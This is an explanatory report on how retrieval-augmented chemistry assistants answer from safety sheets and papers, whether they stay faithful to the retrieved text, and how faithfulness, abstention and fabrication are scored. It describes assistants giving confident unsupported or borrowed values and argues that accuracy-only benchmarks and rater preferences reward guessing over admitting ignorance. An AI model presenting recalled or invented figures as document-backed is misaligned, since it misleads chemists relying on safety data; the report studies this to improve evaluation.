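# Do retrieval-augmented chemistry assistants stay with their documents and say when the answer is missing?

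## How a chemistry assistant answers from documents, and what can go wrong

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a document collection for passages and gives them to a language model along with the question, and the model then writes an answer. Chemists use RAG assistants on research papers, patents, compound databases and safety data sheets (SDSs), the standard documents in which suppliers state a chemical's hazards, properties and handling.

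A language model can answer many chemistry questions without documents, using what it learned in training. Researchers call this parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Chemistry* (2026), a survey, lists three problems with relying on it alone: the training data end at some date, the model produces false statements that read well, and readers cannot see how it reached an answer. Passages from a current document collection can help with all three, but only if they contain the answer. When they do not, the assistant should tell the user. The risk is that it instead answers from parametric knowledge or from information about a similar compound, in the same confident prose as any other answer.

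Suppose, for example, that a user asks for the flash point of 2-methyltetrahydrofuran. The flash point is the lowest temperature at which a liquid gives off enough vapour for a flame to ignite it, so it matters for storage and handling. The compound is closely related to tetrahydrofuran (THF), a common laboratory solvent. Its molecule is a THF ring with a methyl group (a carbon with three hydrogens) attached. The search returns only the sheet for THF.

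### From document to prompt

Safety sheets and papers mostly come as PDF files, so a program first turns them into text. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Safety Data Extraction* (Grill, Bayer and Berlinger, 2026), this step is designed to preserve headings, lists and section boundaries.

A second program cuts the text into passages, or chunks. The simplest method cuts after a fixed number of tokens (words or pieces of words). Others cut at natural breaks or keep each chunk within one section of an article. In *Chunk Twice, Embed Once*, Amiri and Bocklitz (2025) compare chunk sizes from 128 to 512 tokens on chemistry papers. Neighbouring chunks share up to 64 tokens, so that a sentence near a cut may still appear whole in one of them.

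The program then indexes the passages. An embedding model, a neural network trained for the purpose, converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts about similar things get similar vectors. The model converts the user's question the same way. If both vectors have length one, their similarity is the sum of the products of their entries, q·p = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + …, which reaches its maximum of 1 when they point in the same direction. The program ranks all passages by this number. Older keyword methods such as BM25 score passages by the words they share with the question and give rare words more weight.

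Zhong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Chemistry*, use both kinds of search and merge the rankings by reciprocal rank fusion. A passage at rank r in one list earns 1/(k + r) points, where k is a constant, and its points from all lists are added together. Their collection has 32.7 million snippets from chemistry papers alone. They put the five top-ranked passages, called the context, before the question in the model's prompt.

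Nothing in that procedure tests whether a passage answers the question. Retrieval ranks passages by similarity, which measures only relatedness, so it returns a top five even when the collection holds nothing on the compound. A THF sheet, for example, is a very good match for a question about 2-methyltetrahydrofuran by any ordinary similarity measure. The writing step has no built-in check either. Both the context and the model's parametric knowledge influence each token of the answer.

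### Where the fact can drop out

The collection may not contain the fact. The PubChem extract that Zhong and colleagues index holds each molecule's names, notation, weight, formula and synonyms, but no flash points. A search of that extract could find the right compound but not its flash point. Other sources in the same collection might supply the number, if the search reaches them.

The answer may also be in the collection but be separated from the compound's name when the document is split into chunks. Sigma-Aldrich's *Safety Data Sheet* (2026) for 2-methyltetrahydrofuran runs to 16 pages. The compound's name appears on page 1 and again on page 3, under composition. The flash point is on page 7, where the header gives only the product number, 85488, and the name does not appear again until page 11. A chunk cut from page 7 therefore contains the right flash point but does not name the compound.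 On the corresponding page of Sigma-Aldrich's *Safety Data Sheet* (2024) for THF, the abbreviation "THF" appears beside the explosion limit and the vapour pressure. An embedding search for the flash point of 2-methyltetrahydrofuran could therefore rank the THF page above the right one. An overlap of 64 tokens between chunks would not restore the missing name, but the developer could do so by copying the product name into every chunk.

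Text extraction can also lose the meaning of tables, because it depends on the position of each entry. Monument Chemical's *2-Methyltetrahydrofuran (2-MethylTHF)*, a supplier's data sheet, has a clear two-column table of properties, but extracting text from the PDF can also yield a second copy with the values and labels in the wrong order. In that copy, "Flash Point – Closed Cup" is followed by "80°C (176°F)", which is the boiling point. A model that pairs each label with the next number would make a highly flammable solvent look safe at room temperature. Grill and colleagues note that cells in safety sheets often mix values, units and qualifiers, and that plain text extraction misses the hazard pictograms because they are images.

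Research papers add harder cases. *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Recognition and Understanding over Chemical Tables* (2025) describes tables of reaction conditions and results that a reader can interpret only by matching symbols, numbers and drawings. A molecule may be drawn with a number under it and mentioned in the text only by that number. Luo, Shah and colleagues make such material searchable in *Multimodal Search in Chemical Documents and Reactions* (2025) by extracting the diagrams and linking each one to its mentions in the text, since a plain-text index has no such links.

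### Four replies to the flash-point question

The actual flash point of 2-methyltetrahydrofuran is not in much doubt. Sigma-Aldrich lists −10.0 °C, measured in a closed cup (a covered test vessel), and International Furan Chemicals' *2-Methyltetrahydrofuran* (2025) also gives −10 °C. Monument Chemical lists −11 °C.

The flash points listed for THF vary more. The Sigma-Aldrich sheet gives −21.2 °C and Monument Chemical's *Tetrahydrofuran (THF)* gives −20 °C, both closed cup. CAMEO Chemicals' *Tetrahydrofuran*, a US government data sheet, gives 6 °F, or about −14 °C. Stanford's *Tetrahydrofuran*, a web copy of a summary by the US National Research Council, also gives −14 °C.

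Say the search has returned the Sigma-Aldrich sheet for THF. The assistant might reply in any of these ways:

| Reply about 2-methyltetrahydrofuran | Is it true? | Does the context support it? |
|---|---|---|
| "The flash point is −21.2 °C" (the neighbour's value) | No | No: the sheet gives this figure for THF |
| "The flash point is −10 °C" (from parametric knowledge) | Yes | No |
| "The flash point is 4 °C" (invented) | No | No |
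| "The passages cover THF, not 2-methyltetrahydrofuran" | Yes, but it gives no value | Yes |

An answer is correct if it matches the facts. It is faithful, or grounded, if the context supports every claim in it, whether or not the context is true. The reply of −10 °C is correct but unfaithful.

The neighbour's value is the most misleading of the four because the assistant can cite a real sheet for it. A user who looks for "−21.2" in that sheet will find it, and so will an automatic check that searches the context for the number but ignores which compound it belongs to.

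Researchers do not all define unfaithfulness the same way. *ParamMute* (2025), which proposes a way to reduce the influence of parametric knowledge, uses the term for outputs that contradict relevant and accurate context. By that definition, an answer of −10 °C would not be unfaithful, since nothing on a THF sheet contradicts it. The wider definition, which also counts unsupported outputs, is more useful when the answer is missing, because the documents then contain little that an output could contradict.

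It is debatable whether the reply of −10 °C is a fault, since it gave the user the flash point they wanted. *When Context Misleads* (2026) describes a conflict between two legitimate aims, giving true answers and adhering strictly to the context. Relying more on parametric knowledge can help with the first but undermine the second, so the paper's method has a separate mode for each. For a general study aid, the truth mode may be the better choice. For a safety question, the case against it is strong, because the user sees only "−10 °C" or "4 °C" and cannot tell the recalled number from the invented one. Most of that objection falls away if the assistant adds that its figure comes from general knowledge and that the retrieved sheet does not cover the compound, although the number still needs checking.

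An answer can be faithful to its document and still be wrong because the document contains an error. For the same solvent, 2-methyltetrahydrofuran, Sigma-Aldrich's sheet lists a melting point of −20 °C, while International Furan Chemicals and Monument Chemical both list −136 °C. Fisher Scientific's product page *2-Methyltetrahydrofuran, ReagentPlus™, ≥99.5%, Honeywell Burdick & Jackson™* gives "<-20°C", so the Sigma-Aldrich figure probably lost a "less than" sign somewhere. An assistant that repeats −20 °C from the Sigma-Aldrich sheet is faithful to its source but wrong by more than a hundred degrees. Monument Chemical's table has a similar error, giving the flash point as −11 °C and, in brackets, −12 °F, which should be +12 °F. An assistant that repeated the Fahrenheit figure to an American user would be off by 24 degrees.

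### Sufficient context and abstention

Whether an assistant should answer depends on what its context contains. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines context as sufficient for a question if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in that context. "Plausible" means that the answer is the right kind of thing, here a temperature for the compound in question. The definition does not require the answer to be true, so one can apply it without knowing the right answer. The THF sheet is sufficient context for the flash point of THF but not for that of 2-methyltetrahydrofuran. The Sigma-Aldrich sheet with the faulty melting point is sufficient for a question about the melting point.

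Contradictory information also makes a context insufficient under this scheme. For example, Sigma-Aldrich's sheet for 2-methyltetrahydrofuran lists "self-ignition" at 260 °C on page 7 and an "autoignition temperature" of 270 °C on page 8, although the two terms normally mean the same property. An assistant with both pages in its context should report the conflict. If it has only one of them, the context looks sufficient and the user never learns about the conflict.

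It is harder to judge whether a context is sufficient when the answer depends on joining facts. Joren and colleagues let a model combine facts from several passages but not supply a missing link. They also count a context as insufficient if the question needs specialised knowledge that the context lacks. Suppose a question asks for the flash point of 2-methyltetrahydrofuran, and a passage gives it under the systematic name, "2-methyloxolane". A chemist would accept the passage, but read strictly, the definition requires the context to include the synonym too. Anyone who labels chemistry questions as answerable or not therefore has to decide how much chemistry to assume the reader knows.

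An assistant abstains when it replies that the answer is not known or not in the context. Such a reply can still be useful. "The retrieved sheet is for tetrahydrofuran and lists −21.2 °C; I found no value for 2-methyltetrahydrofuran" abstains on the question but lets the user know which sheet to look for. In structured extraction, where a model fills in a form, abstention can be an empty value. Grill and colleagues, for example, instruct their models to return "null" when information is missing. A sheet may also contain the entry "No data available", as Sigma-Aldrich's does for the decomposition temperature. An assistant that repeats this entry is reporting what the supplier states, which is different from finding no sheet at all.

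Abstaining for lack of evidence is different from refusing a dangerous request. The *ChemSafetyBench* (2024) test includes questions about how to synthesise hazardous substances, which an assistant may have good reason to decline even when its context contains a complete procedure. Counting such refusals as abstentions would overstate how often a cautious assistant admits that its documents lack the answer.

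### Why chemistry invites the mix-up

Many compounds have names that differ by a syllable or a digit. For example, 2-methyltetrahydrofuran and 3-methyltetrahydrofuran are different substances with the same formula, C₅H₁₀O. 2-Methylfuran is a third substance, with a flash point of −22 °F (−30 °C) in CAMEO Chemicals' *2-Methylfuran*. Some suppliers also list 2-methyltetrahydrofuran as "tetrahydro-2-methylfuran", which contains the full name "2-methylfuran", so a search that matches fragments of words could easily confuse these two compounds.

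A compound can have many names. CAMEO Chemicals lists fifteen for THF, including "oxolane", "furanidine" and "1,4-epoxybutane". A keyword search for one name misses a document that uses only another.

Written notations have the same problem, but more severely. SMILES is a widely used notation that represents a molecule as a line of characters. PubChemLite's *2-methyltetrahydrofuran* lists CC1CCCO1, and PubChem's *3-Methyltetrahydrofuran* (2025) lists CC1CCOC1. These are different compounds, but their strings differ only in the order of two adjacent characters. Yet C1CCOC1C is also a valid string for 2-methyltetrahydrofuran, and it looks more like the 3-methyl compound's string than the usual one for the 2-methyl compound. Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues (2026) point out in *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* that formats a chemist regards as equivalent are not equivalent for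 a computer and can lead a model to different outputs. Registry numbers avoid much of this problem (96-47-9 for the 2-methyl compound, 13423-15-9 for the 3-methyl one), provided that both the question and the passage include them.

Chemical values also depend on conditions, which a chunk or a short answer can leave out. International Furan Chemicals lists a boiling point of 78 °C for 2-methyltetrahydrofuran, but its mixture with 10.6 per cent water by weight boils at 71 °C. The specification allows at most 0.03 per cent moisture, so a bottle left open to damp air may no longer match the sheet. Sigma-Aldrich lists different viscosities for the solvent at 20 °C and 40 °C. The International Furan Chemicals sheet also gives the solubility of magnesium bromide at 25 °C as "40", without a unit. That figure applies only to this solvent, and an assistant that supplied the missing unit would be guessing.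 Alampara and colleagues add that experiments have "hidden variables", such as seasonal changes in a laboratory's air, which chemists seldom write down. Retrieval cannot recover these variables when they are missing from the documents.

The harm from a borrowed value depends on the property. Using THF's flash point for 2-methyltetrahydrofuran errs on the side of caution, and both liquids are highly flammable at room temperature anyway. Using THF's eye hazard understates the danger, since Sigma-Aldrich's safety sheet lists serious eye irritation for THF but serious eye damage for 2-methyltetrahydrofuran. THF also mixes with water in all proportions, while only about 140 grams of 2-methyltetrahydrofuran dissolve in a litre. A chemist who planned to extract a product from water with 2-methyltetrahydrofuran, but was given THF's entry, would conclude that 2-methyltetrahydrofuran never separates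 from water and give up a procedure that works.

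## How faithfulness and abstention are scored

An evaluator can compare a reply about a flash point with the retrieved passages to test whether it is faithful, or with a reference answer to test whether it is correct. The evaluator can also record whether the assistant answered at all. These checks often disagree, so one number cannot represent all three. *ChemInsight* (2026), a chemistry benchmark, similarly criticizes earlier benchmarks for typically reporting a single score, which hides why a model fails.

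### Grading a short answer claim by claim

To measure faithfulness, a grader splits the answer into separate claims and checks each one against the context:

faithfulness = claims that the context supports ÷ all claims in the answer

Suppose the context consists of four entries from Sigma-Aldrich's sheet for 2-methyltetrahydrofuran: a closed-cup flash point of −10.0 °C, a melting point of −20 °C, a warning of serious eye damage, and a solubility in water of about 140 grams per litre. The assistant writes: "2-Methyltetrahydrofuran has a closed-cup flash point of −10 °C. It melts at −20 °C, boils at 78 °C and mixes with water in all proportions."

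| Claim | Does the context support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| The flash point is −10 °C | Yes | Yes |
| The test used a closed cup | Yes | Yes |
| The melting point is −20 °C | Yes | No: other suppliers list −136 °C |
| The boiling point is 78 °C | No: the passage gives no boiling point | Yes |
| It mixes with water in all proportions | No: the passage contradicts this | No: this is true of THF |

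The context supports three of the five claims, so faithfulness is 60 per cent. A different set of three is true, so the answer is also 60 per cent correct.

The score depends on how the grader splits sentences into claims. If the flash point and the closed cup count as one claim, the same answer's faithfulness falls to two out of four, or 50 per cent. The formula also gives every unsupported claim the same weight. Here the recalled boiling point is harmless, but the false entry on water could do harm. A grader can show this difference by recording contradictions separately from additions.

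An abstention makes no chemical claims, so its faithfulness (supported claims ÷ total claims) is 0 ÷ 0. The evaluator has to leave abstentions out of the average or choose a score for them. If an assistant declines 44 of 100 questions, scoring each abstention as 100% instead of 0% raises its average by 44 percentage points. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without the number of abstentions and the rule for handling them.

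### Scoring the decision to answer

The remaining measures apply to whole questions. In an invented example, two systems take the same 100-question test. Sixty questions are "answerable", meaning the context is sufficient to answer them, and the other 40 are "unanswerable" because the context lacks the answer. System A answers all 100 and gets 48 right. System B answers 50 of the 60 answerable questions and gets 45 of those right. It declines 34 of the 40 unanswerable questions and answers the other 6 wrongly.

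| Measure | Formula | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on answerable questions | right answers to answerable questions ÷ answerable questions | 48/60 = 80% | 45/60 = 75% |
| Coverage | questions answered ÷ all questions | 100/100 = 100% | 56/100 = 56% |
| Selective accuracy | right answers ÷ questions answered | 48/100 = 48% | 45/56 = 80% |
| Fabrication rate | unanswerable questions answered ÷ unanswerable questions | 40/40 = 100% | 6/40 = 15% |
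| Abstention precision | unanswerable questions declined ÷ all questions declined | undefined | 34/44 = 77% |
| Abstention recall | unanswerable questions declined ÷ unanswerable questions | 0/40 = 0% | 34/40 = 85% |
| Net score | right answers − wrong answers | 48 − 52 = −4 | 45 − 11 = 34 |

A benchmark with only the 60 answerable questions would rank A first, but it would not show that A gives an answer every time the documents lack one.

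Fabrication rate and abstention recall always add up to 100 per cent, so either can be calculated from the other. A system can get a recall of 100 per cent and a fabrication rate of zero by declining every question, but its precision would be low. If the documents lacked the answers to 40 of 100 questions, only 40 of its 100 abstentions would be justified.

Precision also depends on the proportion of test questions that are unanswerable. Suppose System B declines each type of question at the same rate as before, but 900 of 1,000 questions are answerable. It would decline 150 answerable and 85 unanswerable questions, and its precision would fall from 77 per cent to 36 per cent. In a laboratory whose documents usually contain the answer, a much larger share of abstentions would be needless than the original test suggests.

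The example assumes that A's answers to unanswerable questions are all wrong, but a model may recall some correct answers from training. If A recalled the true value for 20 of the 40, its selective accuracy would rise to 68 per cent and its net score to 36, slightly ahead of B. Its fabrication rate would still be 100 per cent, because the context supports none of those 20 answers. A measure based only on truth therefore cannot replace one based on the context.

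The net score adds one point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer instead subtracts L points, A scores 48 − 52L and B scores 45 − 11L. B is ahead once L exceeds about 0.07, so even a very small penalty reverses the ranking by accuracy. At L = 9, A scores −420 and B scores −54, while a system that declined every question would score 0. B scores above 0, and so is worth using, only when L is below about 4.

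Some studies count an abstention as mistaken if the model's own answer would have been right, whether or not the context contains the answer. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) describes this approach for several methods that decline when a confidence score falls below a threshold t. The errors are questions that the model declined although its answer was right and questions that it answered wrongly. The methods use the t from 0.01 to 0.99 that gives the fewest errors on a set of development questions. Suppose a model has only the THF sheet but would have correctly recalled −10 °C for 2-methyltetrahydrofuran. Declining is an error by this count but a correct abstention by the definition in the table, so abstention figures from the two kinds of study are not comparable.

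### Why accuracy scoring rewards guessing

If an exam gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average. Guessing therefore scores higher on average than leaving a blank whenever p is above zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this incentive helps to explain why language models give false answers instead of abstaining.

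Their argument starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large collection of text. They compare writing a statement with the simpler task of judging whether a statement is valid. Any language model can serve as such a judge, by accepting every statement to which it gives a probability above a cut-off. If the judge often errs, the model must also write many errors:

err ≥ 2 × err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

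Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_IIV ("IIV" stands for "Is it valid?") is the judge's error rate on an even mixture of valid statements and random errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and wrong statements, and δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training data, which pretraining tends to keep small. Each birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. No pattern links a person to a date, so the judge does badly on any birthday missing from the training data. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

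A melting point that appears in a single paper is a fact similar to a person's birthday, but chemistry has regularities that birthdays lack, so a guess may come close. An assistant falls back on this sort of knowledge, learned in training, when the search fails.

Kalai and colleagues argue that later training does not remove the problem, because most benchmarks reward guessing. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which such a reply may score below a fair answer that contains invented facts. Developers use benchmark scores to choose between models and training methods, so models that guess have an advantage. Retrieval does not remove this advantage, since such grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful.

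Human preferences can also encourage models to guess rather than admit they don't know. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent ones. A reward model learns this preference from their ratings and is then used to guide further training, so it can score a plausible invention above an admission of ignorance.

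Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a mistake in the benchmark question itself. Models would be told to answer only if they are more than t confident, with 1 point for a correct answer, a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a mistake, and 0 points for "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50 per cent, 3 points at 75 per cent, and 9 points at 90 per cent.

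A successor paper in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), includes two real OpenAI models much like Systems A and B. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions without documents, o4-mini gave 20.6 per cent right answers and 76.8 per cent wrong ones. GPT-5-mini gave 16.0 per cent right and 20.8 per cent wrong, and left the rest unanswered. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, although it was wrong more than three times as often. With a prompt stating that abstaining would earn nothing, GPT-5-mini's right answers rose by about 6 percentage points, to 21.8 per cent, and its wrong answers rose by about 56 points, to 76.7 per cent.

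The paper also tested a simple remedy on four larger models in February 2026. Each model answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This lowered accuracy for all four, from 71 to 61 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49 to 36 per cent for Grok 4, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. With one point deducted for each wrong answer, the remedy raised all four scores, from 0.43 to 0.52 points per question for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.02 to 0.21 for Grok 4.

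Parts of this argument have good replies. The mathematics shows which behaviour earns the highest score, but training may not produce that behaviour. Developers can also evidently counteract any incentive to guess that accuracy scoring may create. OpenAI publishes results on many of the benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining, yet GPT-5-mini left 63 per cent of SimpleQA questions unanswered.

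The proof also covers only tests in which an abstention always earns nothing. A retrieval test can include questions whose correct answer is "the context does not say". If an evaluator gives one point for each right answer and each justified abstention, System A scores 48 out of 100 and System B scores 79. Abstaining then earns more on average than answering whenever the chance that the answer is missing is greater than the chance of answering correctly from the context. Kalai and colleagues doubt that specialised tests can change much while the main benchmarks reward guessing. That is a fair point about developers' incentives, but it does not make such tests worse measurements.

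The *Nature* paper acknowledges that people seldom state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so a benchmark that states one is less like ordinary use. It also notes that some errors are more serious than others. The developer of a chemistry assistant is better placed than most to deal with this, since they could write standing instructions that require more certainty before the system gives a flash point than before it gives the colour of a powder.

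### What a blank earns on ChemBench

ChemBench, a set of nearly 2,800 chemistry questions, mostly multiple choice, scores a blank answer the same as a wrong one. LamaLab, the University of Jena research group that leads the benchmark's development, publishes the scoring code. According to LamaLab's *API Reference*, a multiple-choice answer passes only if the selected options match the key exactly, and a numerical answer passes only if its error is below 1 per cent of the target. An empty answer passes neither test. Refusals also earn no credit, but LamaLab states that the program detects them and reports them with the results.

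Inspect Evals' *ChemBench*, a version for the UK government's Inspect evaluation software, uses text patterns to find the answer in a reply and then reports accuracy. A reply of "I don't know" contains no answer for the patterns to find.

Multiple-choice questions reward guessing even more. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that models can often answer them by elimination instead of chemical reasoning, and gives an example from ChemBench. With four options, a blind guess scores a quarter of a point on average, and a guess after ruling out two wrong options scores half a point.

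*LLM-Based Scientific Assistants for Knowledge Extraction* (Exler, Raimann and colleagues, 2026) describes ChemBench's scoring differently, as a grade from 0 to 1 based on the share of true positives and negatives, which would allow partial credit. Taken literally, this rule would favour a blank over a poor guess. With four options and one right answer, selecting nothing classifies three options correctly and scores 0.75, while selecting one wrong option scores 0.5. Guessing would raise the expected score only if the chance of being right were above 50%, as under the net score. Two studies that both report "a ChemBench score" may have rewarded guessing differently, so anyone comparing them should first check which rule each one used.

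The numerical rule also has problems with chemical data. Its one per cent tolerance is 0.78 degrees for a target of 78 °C, but 3.5 degrees for the same temperature expressed as 351 K. An answer of 80 °C would therefore fail, while the equivalent answer in kelvin would pass. The published function multiplies the target by 0.01 without first removing any minus sign. For a target of −10 °C, the error must therefore be less than −0.1, so even the exact answer fails. This flaw affects only questions with negative or zero targets, but many flash points and melting points are negative.

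### Stated confidence

If an assistant could reliably indicate how sure it is, users could decide which answers to check. The 2025 ChemBench study by Mirza, Alampara and colleagues found that models often cannot do this. In the University of Jena's account of the study, *Artificial intelligence in modern chemistry*, group leader Kevin Jablonka warns about models that give wrong answers with high conviction. Chemists who took the same kind of test hesitated more often and questioned their own conclusions.

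*SciPredict AI Research Scientist*, which tests how well models predict the results of experiments in chemistry and other sciences, reports a similar contrast. The models were right 14 to 26 per cent of the time, and about 20 per cent of the time even when they reported very high confidence and judged the outcome highly predictable. Human experts were no more accurate overall, at about 20 per cent, but their ratings, unlike the models', would help a chemist decide which predictions to trust. The experts were right on about 5 per cent of the questions they judged infeasible to predict and up to about 80 per cent of those they judged feasible.

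Outside chemistry, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) finds that models are overconfident on average, most of all on hard tests, but underconfident on the easiest ones. A developer who sets a confidence threshold using easy questions is therefore likely to let through too many wrong answers on hard ones.

However, models do have some information about their own errors. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) computes GPT-4o's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to the answer options, instead of asking it for a rating. When GPT-4o was later allowed to abstain, it did so more often on questions where its confidence had been lower, even without instructions about a threshold. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), four reasoning models each took four tests, first without and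 then with the option to abstain. In all sixteen combinations of model and test, the models abstained more often on questions they had previously answered wrongly.

These studies measure a model's confidence that an answer is true, not whether the context contains it. A confidence threshold would not stop a model from giving a flash point it confidently recalls from training, even when the context doesn't contain that value.

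### Language models as judges

Researchers often use another language model, a model judge, to grade free-text answers and recognise abstentions. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) instructs a judge to choose between three labels: "unanswerable" if the reply states that information is missing, "abstain" if it declines in some other way, and "answer" if it gives an answer, right or wrong. These labels let an evaluator separate reports of missing evidence from most refusals of dangerous requests. Some replies fit more than one label. For example, "The sheet covers only THF, but the flash point should be near −20 °C" states that the information is missing but gives a value anyway. The judge has to choose one label, and its choice affects the fabrication rate.

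*Know Or Not* (Foo, Prasad and Khoo, 2025) uses model judges to test how assistants respond when the answer is missing. Its software breaks documents into single facts and has a model write one question and answer from each. It then discards pairs that are too similar, so that no remaining pair should answer another's question. For each test question, it removes the matching pair from the collection and builds the context from what is left. One judge decides whether the assistant abstained. If the assistant answered, a judge compares its answer with the expected one.

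One of their sample questions asks which Apollo mission lasted longest. The context contains facts about Apollo 11 and the Space Shuttle but nothing that identifies the mission, and the model replies "Apollo 17". A judge that compares this reply with the expected answer will mark it correct, even though the model failed to abstain when the context did not contain the answer. A judge needs to see the context to test whether it supports a reply. With only a reference answer, it would also approve the flash point of −10 °C recalled from training and reject the melting point of −20 °C copied faithfully from Sigma-Aldrich's sheet.

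The procedure would need care with chemical documents, because similar wording is a poor guide to whether two sentences state the same fact. Suppose the software removes "2-methyltetrahydrofuran has a flash point of −10 °C" but leaves "2-methyloxolane ignites from 14 °F". Both sentences give the same temperature for the same compound. The context would still contain the answer, and the evaluator would penalise an assistant for finding it.

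To validate the judges, Foo and colleagues have people label a sample of replies drawn from every experimental condition, and then measure how often the labels agree. Raw agreement can mislead when one label is rare. If 10 of 100 replies are abstentions, a judge that never detects one still agrees with the human labels 90 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, one of the measures they suggest, corrects for this:

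κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For that judge, the observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance are both 90 per cent, so κ is zero. Foo and colleagues also suggest using the human labels to improve the judge's instructions. An evaluator who does this needs human labels on a new sample for the final check, because the revised instructions may fit the old sample too closely.

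Even a fairly good judge can distort a low fabrication rate. System B declines to answer 34 of the 40 unanswerable questions. If a judge mistakes one in ten of those abstentions for answers, the measured fabrication rate is about 24 per cent instead of the true 15.

Judges also make errors of substance. The *Nature* paper cites evidence that they sometimes mark long, wrong answers as correct even in mathematics, where the answer is usually definite. *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (2024), which introduced the ChemCrow assistant, used an early chemistry judge that was told to grade only whether a reply addressed the task and whether the overall reasoning was sound. A well-argued reply with one wrong number could score well under those criteria, so expert chemists should grade replies too, as they did for ChemCrow.

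A judge of chemistry answers must recognise when different names or units mean the same thing. For example, 14 °F equals −10 °C, and 140 milligrams per millilitre equals 140 grams per litre, but 140 milligrams per litre is a thousand times less. The judge should accept "2-methyloxolane" for 2-methyltetrahydrofuran and reject "2-methylfuran", even though it looks at least as similar to the original name.

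Stereochemistry, the arrangement of a molecule's atoms in space, is harder to score because it matters for some questions and not others. 2-Methyltetrahydrofuran exists in two mirror-image forms, whose SMILES strings can differ by a single "@" sign. Both forms boil at the same temperature, so a judge can ignore the sign in a question about boiling points, but not in a question about which form a reaction produced. Agreement on general-knowledge questions is little evidence that a judge handles such cases correctly. Evaluators can test a judge with pairs of answers that differ only in a unit, a synonym or a stereochemical mark. They can also use ordinary software to convert units and compare molecular structures by fixed rules.

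## Chemistry tests in which the document lacks the answer

To measure a fabrication rate, an evaluator needs questions that the context definitely cannot answer, and few chemistry datasets contain any. ChemLit-QA, a collection of questions on research papers, includes a set of negative items. Biologists have written literature questions with "insufficient information" as an answer choice. The most direct figures for chemistry come from a simpler task, filling in forms from safety data sheets, because a sheet rarely contains the information for every field.

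### ChemLit-QA

*ChemLit-QA* (Wellawatte, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is a dataset of more than 1,000 entries, each with a question, an answer and a context from the chemistry literature. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo generated the entries, an automated procedure filtered them, and chemists then evaluated them. Wellawatte and colleagues first presented the dataset at a workshop in 2024, which explains the choice of model.

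Each entry in *ChemLit-QA* is based on one chunk of a paper and contains a question, its answer and the sentences that support the answer. Chemists corrected the answers and supporting sentences, and marked how hard each question is and which of seven kinds of reasoning it needs, such as causal or comparative. GPT-4o then graded these reference answers, rather than any assistant's answers, against their contexts. Faithfulness averaged 0.99 out of 1, and the score for information missing from the context averaged 0.0.

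The context in the main set therefore always contains the answer, so an assistant that never abstains could get everything right. Wellawatte and colleagues add two smaller sets. ChemLit-QA-multi contains multi-hop questions, which need facts from several passages. ChemLit-QA-neg contains negative data and is meant for hallucination detection. Detecting an unsupported answer is a different skill from not writing one, because a detector compares a finished answer with the context, while an assistant has to detect that the answer is missing before it writes. A model might well reject "−21.2 °C" as the flash point of 2-methyltetrahydrofuran when asked to check it against the THF sheet, but still give that figure when asked for the flash point.

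An evaluator could also use the main set to test abstention. Every entry lists the six chunks most similar to its source chunk, ranked by cosine similarity, the same kind of measure that retrieval uses. Replacing the source chunk with these six would give the assistant closely related text, much like the THF sheet. A chemist would have to check that none of the six contains the answer, because papers often repeat a finding in the abstract, results and conclusion.

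Questions about failed experiments would give a chemistry test more natural examples of missing answers. Alampara and colleagues point out that the literature reports only successes, so failed experiments and discarded results never appear in published datasets. A chemist who asks whether a reaction fails with a certain solvent will often get papers about the solvents that worked. The assistant should reply that these papers do not mention the solvent, which is easy to confuse with saying that nobody has had trouble with it.

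### Literature questions with an "insufficient information" option

The best-known test of this kind is LitQA2. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) used it to develop an assistant called PaperQA2 in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*. Experts wrote its 248 multiple-choice questions, mostly about obscure findings in recent biology papers. The answer should appear in the body of a paper but not in its abstract, and ideally nowhere else in the literature. Each question includes the option "Insufficient information to answer this question". Choosing it counts as declining, except on a few questions that have no answer by design, where it counts as correct.

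PaperQA2 converts the question into keywords, fetches papers, ranks their chunks by similarity and passes the top 30 to a language model. The model summarises whatever in each chunk bears on the question and scores the chunk's relevance out of 10. The prompt includes a warning that the excerpt may be irrelevant. In a separate call, a language model then writes the answer from the best summaries, with instructions to reply "I cannot answer" if they are insufficient. PaperQA2 can also search again.

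The relevance step adds a check that ordinary retrieval lacks. When Skarlinski and colleagues removed it, accuracy fell significantly. But the step only helps if the model performing it is good enough. When GPT-3.5-Turbo or Llama 3 70B performed it, accuracy was lower than with no relevance step.

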